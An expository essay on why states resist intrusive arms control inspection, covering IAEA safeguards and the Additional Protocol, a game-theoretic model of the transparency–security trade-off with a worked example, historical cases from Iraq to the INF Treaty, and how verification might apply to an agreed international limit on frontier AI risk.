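# Resistance to intrusive inspection: the IAEA Additional Protocol, chemical weapons challenge inspections and an agreed AI risk level

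## What inspections check, and what an agreed AI risk level would require

Arms control verification checks whether states keep to the weapons limits they have accepted. Each state reports what it holds, and inspectors compare the report with what they find on site. States have often agreed to a limit and then resisted inspection. Many refused or delayed the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to nuclear safeguards that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to request a short-notice inspection of any site, called a challenge inspection, but no state has requested one. States could also resist inspections under an agreed AI risk level, a limit set between states on how much catastrophic risk the most advanced AI systems ("frontier AI") may impose.

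### From a limit to a finding

The nuclear case shows the whole procedure best because states have checked each other's nuclear promises for more than fifty years. The central treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has been in force since 1970 and has two classes of member. Members that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 are nuclear-weapon states, and there are five: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

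Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states must accept checks (safeguards) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes civil nuclear energy. The five weapon states have no such duty. They have volunteered some or all of their civilian nuclear material and plants for inspection, and the agency chooses which of these to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), they made these offers partly to calm fears that inspections would put the nuclear industries of the other states at a commercial disadvantage. The complaint that inspection harms the inspected country is therefore not new.

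A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material in peaceful use under IAEA verification. Suppose such a state runs one reactor and one plant that makes the fuel. It files an initial report of all its nuclear material and describes the design of both facilities. After that, it keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. The initial report is an example of a declaration, which is a state's own account to an international body of the materials, sites or activities that a treaty covers.

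Inspectors then check the reports against the plant's records, measure the material, take samples and apply seals. On a routine visit they may enter only the points in the plant that the state and the agency agreed on beforehand. The agency normally gives a week's notice, or at least 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, though it may make some visits without notice. Some procedures are designed to prevent specific kinds of cheating. For example, a state that had secretly removed fuel from its reactor could bring in a replacement from the fuel plant for the day of the inspection, and the inspectors would count the same material twice. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time, or nearly so.

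Finally, the agency sends the state a statement of results, usually within 60 days of an inspection, and reports its conclusions once a year to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, so the agency aims to provide "credible assurances" instead.

An IAEA finding of non-compliance carries no automatic penalty. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency can inspect, weigh evidence and report a state to the UN Security Council, but penalties depend on the Council and individual governments.

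The system for chemical weapons is similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them for every member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance through regular inspections and can also send inspectors when one member suspects another of a violation. Enforcement has the same weakness as in the nuclear system. Wasil recounts that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto and had pledged to support Syria.

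### Correct and complete

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state reports 100 kilograms of plutonium at one site. Inspectors can check whether that figure is correct by weighing the plutonium. But if the state has a second site that it never mentioned, the declaration is incomplete even if the figure is correct. Weighing the plutonium at the first site will not reveal this, so to check completeness, inspectors have to look for places and material the state has not listed.

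The gap can also be inside a building that inspectors already visit. The glossary's example is a state that puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, lets the reactor turn some of it into plutonium, and then takes it out. Every item on the state's list could still be accurate.

For about two decades the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. In 1995, according to a chronology by the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's Board reaffirmed that safeguards under these agreements should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older system, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker found no known major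 failure of the stronger system that adds the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under any of the strongest systems, and the count excludes any that went undiscovered.

The IAEA faced a completeness question in Iran. After visits in 2019 and 2020, it found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared, and it then spent years asking where the particles came from. It could not answer that by checking the accounts of Iran's declared plants.

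The wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusions reflects this distinction. For 2024, the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol in force. For another 61 states with the protocol and 31 without it, its conclusion covered only "declared" material. The agency accepted the lists from these 92 states but could not confirm that they were complete. This does not mean it suspected those states. For the group of 61, it had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared material.

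### What a state may cover up, and what rivals can see anyway

Inspectors looking for undeclared material want to enter more places, and some of those places hold secrets unrelated to any violation. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the inspected state shroud equipment or restrict routes while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access for several reasons, including to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive" information, which would help someone else build a weapon.

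Enrichment plants show why both sides might want this. These plants spin uranium gas through long rows of linked centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Inspectors need to know that a plant declared for reactor fuel is not enriching uranium beyond the level that fuel requires. The operator does not want them to learn how to build a centrifuge. The IAEA describes a special inspection routine for these plants. The routine predates the Additional Protocol but rests on the same bargain. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look around, measure radiation and take samples, under procedures that protect sensitive details.

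States also monitor each other without consent through national technical means, which are tools a state operates by itself, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these alone. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It counts ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

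Larger treaties have no such clauses in that database, but national monitoring still matters to them. According to Baker, the IAEA's search for secret plants depends partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. These tips help with completeness, but only some governments own good satellites, and an accused government can say that its enemies invented the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as one reason for a neutral body of inspectors, whose findings are harder to dismiss as political.

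### Three ways to write an AI risk level

No agreed AI risk level is in force between states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing after a research workshop in April 2026, treat an AI treaty as hypothetical and set aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow one. There are only proposals, and the limit in them could take at least three forms.

The most literal form of an agreed AI risk level is a stated probability of catastrophe. Governments might agree that no AI system may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing some defined number of deaths (the figure is illustrative). The declaration would then be an estimate supported by an argument. Belfield (2024) suggests something similar in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies might have to submit a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe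 before they start it, as operators of nuclear power plants do. But Belfield names no probability, which leaves open how safe is safe enough. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe, so they would have to judge the quality of the reasoning behind the estimate.

A list of capabilities that no AI model may have would be more concrete. Baker gives, without endorsing it, a sample rule that developers should stop training a large model if its ability to attack computer systems reaches a certain level on an objective test. The declaration would be a set of test results, which an inspector could in principle reproduce. But Belfield observes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A company could therefore break the rule before anyone, including the company itself, knew.

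That is Belfield's main reason for preferring a threshold on compute, the chips and processing used to train or run AI models. Developers plan and pay for compute in advance. Belfield sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). By his figures, that is five times the compute used for GPT-4, and in September 2024 it was at the limit of what any developer had used. He wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems.

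In Belfield's scheme, crossing this line would trigger tests and closer scrutiny but would not be a violation, because the threshold is a proxy for capability and risk, which are what governments care about. A stricter treaty could prohibit crossing the same kind of threshold.

Belfield also describes an international arrangement in which national regulators would apply the threshold at home and an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor them. To press states to comply, a further agreement would bar them from importing advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. The parallel with nuclear material is fairly good here. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three companies at many of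 its steps.

Tracking chips is a less reliable way to track danger than tracking nuclear material. Weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so tracking it comes close to tracking the danger. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and an inspector can't tell which by counting the processors. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. A limit on computing power would therefore be the easiest form of agreed risk level for inspectors to check, but the furthest from what governments want to limit. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would address that danger more directly, but inspectors could not easily measure it.

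Under any of the three, inspectors would have to check both correctness (whether a developer's report about a model was accurate) and completeness (whether there was another model or data centre that nobody had reported).

### Three objections that people run together

Governments and companies can object to such a system on grounds of secrecy, cheating or sovereignty. People often raise these objections together, but each needs a different answer.

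The secrecy objection is that inspectors would learn things they should not know. Baker expects the users of AI chips to fear that verification would expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs. A state can have this fear even if it follows every rule and believes that its rivals do too, so inspections that reveal less would help.

The cheating objection is that rivals would report falsely and get away with it. This objection would remain even if inspectors saw no secrets. Baker adds that if a state thinks its rival can cheat unseen, it has a reason to cheat first, before it falls behind, so weak verification can push even a reluctant state into breaking the rule. Inspections that reveal more would help, but those are the inspections the secrecy objection is about. The same government can sincerely hold both objections, because it may want deep access to its rival's data centres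 while granting very little access to its own.

The sovereignty objection is that no outside body should set the level. A government that rejects foreign authority over its AI industry would refuse even an inspection that exposed no secrets and missed no violations. Baker lists respect for national sovereignty and the protection of secrets as separate pressures on nuclear negotiators. The distinction is useful when a government pleads secrecy, because one can ask whether it would accept an inspection that kept its secrets safe. If it would still refuse, it has other reasons besides secrecy.

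The history of nuclear and chemical inspections is mostly relevant to secrecy and cheating, the two objections that better inspections might answer. It is less useful for the dispute over who may set a risk level for AI, because the members of both treaties had already accepted a limit when they argued about how far inspectors could go.

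## Why access that reassures one state can endanger another

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory on the conflict between the secrecy and cheating objections. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the access that lets a state prove it is keeping its promise can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of cheating does not fully explain these refusals, because a state that keeps its promise could ease that fear by letting the other side look.

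### A game between a monitor and an inspected state

In their model, two states bargain over a dispute, round after round. The monitor fears that the inspected state will arm in secret. (Only one side can arm in the basic version, but similar results hold when both can.) Each round has five steps:

1. The monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers the inspected state a share of what they are disputing. "Conflict" can mean invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a costly arms race.
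2. The inspected state chooses to be open or closed to monitoring. If it stays closed, the monitor has only its spies and national technical means. If it opens, the monitor also gets inspectors, overflights or reports.
3. The inspected state accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone knows at once.
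5. Before the next round, the monitor receives a signal about whether the other side tried to arm. The signal can miss an attempt but never gives a false alarm.

Without a deal, the inspected state stays closed and arms itself, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. The state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the monitor already expects. So in this model, refusing inspectors is poor evidence of a hidden weapons programme.

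In a deal, the inspected state doesn't arm, and the monitor makes more generous offers in return but stops if it catches the inspected state cheating. Sometimes the monitor's own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which involves no inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to open up enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm it than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe.

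If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit on access, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing militarily by agreeing.

### The two conditions for a deal with inspections

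Proposition 3 in the paper gives two inequalities that must both hold for a deal with inspections to be possible. The versions below use words in place of most subscripts.

Deterrence condition:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × [B(armed) − B(punished)]

Safety condition:

1 + δ × A(open) − k + δ × [λ × B(armed) + (1 − λ) × B(no deal)] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the monitor and B is the inspected state.
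- δ (between 0 and 1) is how much a payoff in the next round is worth today.
- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt while B is open. It measures openness.
- A(open) is what the monitor expects from a conflict that begins while B is open.
- B(armed) is what B expects from a conflict after it has newly armed.
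- B(no deal) is what B gets if the two go back to having no deal.
- B(punished) is what B gets if the monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor prefers conflict with an open B to having no deal, this is B's value from that conflict. Otherwise it equals B(no deal).
- 1 ÷ (1 − δ) is everything there is to share: 1 per round, added up over all future rounds and discounted.
- S is the surplus from a deal. It is that total minus B(punished) and minus the monitor's own fallback, which is the better of A(open) and what it gets with no deal.

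The left side of the deterrence condition is what B risks by cheating in secret. B loses the surplus if the attempt succeeds, because success is public, and also if the attempt fails but the monitor detects it. The right side is what B hopes to gain from arming, minus the cost.

The safety condition adds up each side's best way out. The monitor could attack while B is open, and B could shut the inspectors out and then arm. If the two exits together are worth more than the total, no division of the total can keep both sides in the deal. (The 1 at the start is the current round, which they have already shared.)

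### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Coe and Vaynman's. Let δ = 0.9, so there are 10 units to share. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 units and succeeds with probability 0.3. If conflict breaks out while the inspected state is closed, the monitor expects 5 units and the inspected state 3, and the fighting destroys the other 2. If it breaks out once the inspected state has newly armed, the monitor expects 2 and the inspected state 7. The monitor's own intelligence would detect an attempt with probability 0.2.

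Without a deal, the inspected state and the monitor fight. The inspected state could get about 4.84 units by arming round after round, and the monitor could get 5 by fighting. Together that is 9.84 units, but arming is expected to leave only 9.73 of the original 10, too few to give both sides those amounts. Fighting leaves the monitor with 5 units and the inspected state with 3, so a deal would save the 2 units that conflict destroys.

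A deal without inspectors fails because the inspected state would cheat. It would risk 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) × 2, or about 0.79, to gain −0.1 + 0.27 × (7 − 3), or 0.98.

Suppose the inspected state now opens up, and each unit of openness above 0.2 moves some conflict value from it to the monitor, because inspectors notice things that would help the monitor in a fight.

| Conflict value moved per unit of openness | Lowest openness that deters cheating | Highest openness that is safe | Result |
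|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | no limit | deal possible |
| 1 | 0.39 | no limit | deal possible |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | no deal |

At a rate of 3, openness of 0.62 would raise the monitor's conflict value to 6.26. The two exit values in the safety condition would then add up to about 10.31, more than the 10 units available. At openness of 0.50, the inspected state is just about safe, but cheating is worthwhile. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the rate passes roughly 2.6.

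The minimum openness a deal requires also rises with the rate at which inspections improve the monitor's prospects in a fight. As those prospects improve, the monitor will concede less in a deal, so the inspected state has less to lose by cheating.

Better satellites could solve the problem without any inspectors. If they raised the monitor's own detection rate from 0.2 to 0.35, a closed deal would work.

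In practice, the rate depends mostly on which other secrets are kept near what inspectors want to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Making weapons from the material is quicker, takes less space and could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases.

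### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, notes that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and made the lifting of sanctions depend on disarmament.

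According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, inspectors removed most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities even without its full cooperation. But they could not show that nothing was left. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, recalls that Iraq's account of its programmes grew from three pages to more than ten thousand, and that the commission still could not guarantee full disarmament. A handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax would have mattered militarily, so inspectors had to look for very small items, in principle anywhere.

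Access "anywhere" included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes and guard Saddam. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam's domestic opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, as well as reports that it used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

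US officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The inspectors left in 1998, and a US-led coalition invaded in 2003. Investigators then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

This is strong evidence that Saddam feared inspections for reasons unrelated to hidden weapons, but weaker evidence that the trade-off alone prevented a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides know how dangerous inspections are to the inspected state, but by their own account Washington largely did not. Saddam may have misread Washington too. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that he knew he had no weapons and assumed the Americans knew it as well. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found plenty of evidence against the common explanation that he wanted Iran to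 think he might still be armed, and none for it.

The United States may also have been offering Iraq nothing in return for openness. MERIP's *A Case for Concern Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had kept Iraq's weapons capacity acceptably low, and that the crisis in the Security Council came from a US policy of regime change that no other member officially shared. If Saddam expected Washington to keep trying to remove him whatever he revealed, he had little reason to open up, even to inspectors who leaked nothing.

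In 2002 Iraq demanded respect for its "dignity, sovereignty, and territorial integrity" as a condition for letting inspectors return, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, which urged Washington to reject Iraq's terms. The captured tapes suggest that Iraq had a more specific worry.

A neutral inspectorate should in theory avoid the trade-off, since it could tell the monitor only whether the other side had complied. UNSCOM was meant to be neutral, but according to Sellström its main intelligence support came from Western agencies whose governments wanted Saddam out of power, and they kept giving it stories of Iraqi non-compliance. He says the resulting distrust made inspection harder.

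### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this difference to how much each side could observe on its own. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 held down spending on large warships until the mid-1930s without using inspectors.

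Armies and aircraft were harder to count. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and factories could switch from commercial planes to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown by supervising defeated Germany after 1919. But Britain did not want anyone inspecting its own stocks of war material. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some of these stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

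Britain was hiding its weakness partly from France, a friend. Under the Locarno treaty, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that inspectors would show France how little that promise was worth. The episode shows that inspections can expose weakness, but it only loosely fits the model, in which the monitor itself exploits the secret, because France was very unlikely to attack Britain.

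Both superpowers understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. The CIA advised in 1951 that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but expose more American secrets. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* compares two attempts to cap long-range nuclear forces. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants either. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on satellites instead. Satellites could count missile silos but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

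That fits the theory, but satellites were not the only change. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and that a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 the gap had narrowed. Two negotiations are too few to establish which change made the agreement possible.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better test because inspections were part of the deal. It banned a class of land-based missiles carried on trucks, which satellites could easily lose track of. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later began to realise that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could demand to see, for example, a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

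The second round produced a narrower method. A Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20 from outside and had an identical first stage, but its second stage had different dimensions. American engineers designed a radiation sensor for the factory gate that could check those dimensions without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors would learn whether a banned missile was leaving but very little about the permitted one. In the worked example's terms, the sensor raised the chance of detection while moving less conflict value to the other side.

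The Soviet Union also changed its mind because political leaders concluded that the armed forces were mainly hiding their own disorder. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman reasonably treat this as a revised estimate of the military risk, but the secrets were the same as before, and the estimate changed because the politicians' judgment had replaced the military's.

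### What these cases can and cannot establish

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ in period, weapons and type of government. Officials in these different settings worried about the trade-off and sometimes turned down access because of it. The cases are not a random sample of failed or untried agreements, so they do not show how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes spending that the trade-off may not have caused. The paper claims only that the trade-off probably explains "a substantial portion" of failures.

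There is also a risk of circularity. The severity of the trade-off depends on what officials believed, and much of the evidence for their beliefs comes from the same debates in which they accepted or refused inspections. Public positions are especially unreliable evidence. For example, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

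In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) dealt with the sampling problem by covering all 24 kinds of weapon technology that states have used in modern times. They examined 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. For each case, they assessed how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

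| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: limits checked from a distance |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: close inspection, which states accepted | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

Nuclear technology is dangerous but has few uses, usually at separate sites. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but raised no broader military concerns. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

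Anti-satellite weapons are hard to distinguish from other spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and American negotiators struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. Inspecting spacecraft might have helped, but by then satellites served much of the US military and economy, and the Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

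Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of being hard to recognise and widely used a "dead zone". They put five cases in it, including drones and cyber weapons, and found only one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. They expect AI to end up there too, but this is an extrapolation because AI is not one of the technologies they coded.

Their study is broader than Coe and Vaynman's but not independent of it, because Vaynman is an author of both. The authors also did the coding themselves, using only two grades, "high" and "low". They read SALT I differently, which gives the treaty a third plausible cause. They argue that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in silos and launching its space rockets from well-known open sites, so the United States could tell them apart whether or not its satellites had improved.

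### Domestic politics and the wish for a better deal

Many earlier writers blamed domestic politics, especially in the United States, where hawks rejected agreements that doves thought safe. Coe and Vaynman reply that the two camps disagreed about how much monitoring was enough. If inspections had not endangered either side's security, both governments could have accepted as much monitoring as the most suspicious hawk demanded, which would have settled the disagreement.

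The reply works for hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not for people who oppose the treaty itself and raise verification because it is a respectable objection, or for leaders who dislike any outside authority. A paper prepared for the US arms control agency in 1963 listed military exposure as the main Soviet fear about inspectors, but added that Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to an authority on their territory that they did not control. But in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to lose, so principle was evidently not its only reason for resisting inspectors.

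Another rival explanation is that states arm to be stronger than their opponents, not equal to them. Although the weaker side would also have to sign, Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer a treaty that fixes its lead, because that is cheaper than arming.

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that both sides have to want a deal before verification matters. Each also wants the best possible terms, so a government may hold out, or hide its interest to keep its rival from demanding more. He sees little sign that today's great powers fear the consequences of failure enough to get past this stage.

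The model cannot produce this kind of failure. The monitor makes one offer per round, and each side knows everything about the other's position except whether it is secretly arming, so they never lose a possible deal by haggling. The model is therefore more convincing about when a deal is impossible than about when states will make one. Even if inspections leaked no secrets, Weisiger's great powers could still fail to agree.

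### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

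The trade-off explains part of this. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union had objected to compulsory inspections because they would collect information unrelated to testing, "in short, espionage". The trade-off explains the gap between the two numbers less well. The Soviet Union had already accepted foreign inspectors in principle, and four more visits a year to so large a country would not obviously have made a safe arrangement dangerous.

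Daley attributes both numbers to political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not to technical calculations. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. By his account, Gallagher argues that instruments can show how large an explosion they would miss and how often, but politicians decide whether verification with that remaining risk is "adequate".

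Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always find more risk. For example, a state might muffle the shock of a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical the method was. Opponents assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the costs and odds determine the lowest level of openness that deters cheating. If Gallagher is right, that level also depends on who is arguing and what they want from the argument. The model can account for some of this, because it already includes officials' estimates of the odds, but it cannot easily account for an opponent who raises the required level each time negotiators reach it. Daley adds that the two problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to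 restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty, and opponents use that uncertainty to demand even more intrusive access.

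## The Additional Protocol and the states that refused or delayed it

The Additional Protocol grew largely out of the covert weapons programme that the IAEA uncovered in Iraq in 1991.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. About twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they always found it there. Iraqi scientists were also working on uranium enrichment that Iraq had never declared, in other buildings at the centre that inspectors had no right to enter on a routine visit.

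The largest part of the programme used calutrons, big machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. American engineers had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then dropped the method because it was very inefficient. Few outsiders therefore thought to look for it. Iraq built one calutron plant at Tarmiya, began a second at Ash Sharqat and declared neither.

Iraq also planned to use nuclear material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make a single bomb from its highly enriched reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, though perhaps too late. The Gulf War stopped the project before Iraq could build the bomb.

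After the war, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider powers. In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military site near Fallujah. The inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted its enrichment work the following month.

NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, names two more cases behind the reform that followed. North Korea failed to give accurate and timely declarations and then refused to cooperate. South Africa announced that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and taken them apart, so the agency had to work out whether everything was accounted for.

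The Additional Protocol would have closed only part of the gap in Iraq. It lets inspectors visit any building on a declared site, so they could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya was not on any list of declared sites, so the agency would have needed a tip or a suspicious photograph before it knew to request access there.

### What the protocol adds

The IAEA first used powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples in places its inspectors could enter. Other measures needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's Board approved a model text for them, INFCIRC/540. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join must accept the whole model, while nuclear-weapon states and states outside the NPT can choose parts of it.

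The first change is a much longer declaration. A state must describe:

- every building on a nuclear site, with a map
- its research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material
- workshops that make centrifuge parts and other listed equipment
- uranium mines
- exports of listed equipment, and imports if the agency asks
- its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

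The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state updates most of it every year.

The second change is complementary access, the short-notice visits that the protocol allows. The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already on a site for another inspection and want to see a different building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They have a stronger right to enter some kinds of places than others.

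| Place | Reason for the visit | If the state cannot let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a site with declared nuclear material, or a uranium mine | To check that nothing undeclared is there | The text offers no substitute for access |
| A declared place without nuclear material, such as a centrifuge workshop | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer by other means |
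| Anywhere else the agency names | To take environmental samples and resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make the same effort, for example by allowing samples next door |

The protocol is therefore weaker than the phrase "anywhere, anytime" suggests, especially in the last row. The model text also bars the agency from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose which sites to visit.

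Inspectors can learn a lot from even a short visit through environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment leaves dust that is hard to clean away completely, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is. The protocol also provides for sampling over wide areas, which might help inspectors find a plant nobody had identified, but the Board must approve that method before the agency can use it.

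Managed access can protect weapons knowledge, commercial secrets, or a plant's safety and security. A state may cover a machine, but not in a way that stops inspectors from finding out whether the room contains undeclared uranium.

### One visit from question to conclusion

Suppose a state bound by the rules in the model text has a research reactor and declares the building next to it as a store for spare parts. A satellite photograph shows large new ventilation stacks on the store's roof, which spare parts do not need.

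The agency first asks the state to explain. It may skip this step only if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. The state replies that it has moved a paint shop into the building. The agency is not satisfied, because the state's latest declaration does not mention a paint shop.

Some weeks later, inspectors at the reactor for a routine inspection hand over a written notice that names the building, gives the reason for the visit and lists what they plan to do. Two hours later they go in with state officials, who may accompany them as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors. The state asks for managed access because one room holds a machine built to a customer's secret design. Both sides agree to cover the machine with a sheet. The inspectors look around, measure radiation and take wipe samples from the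 floor, the ducts and the outside of the sheet.

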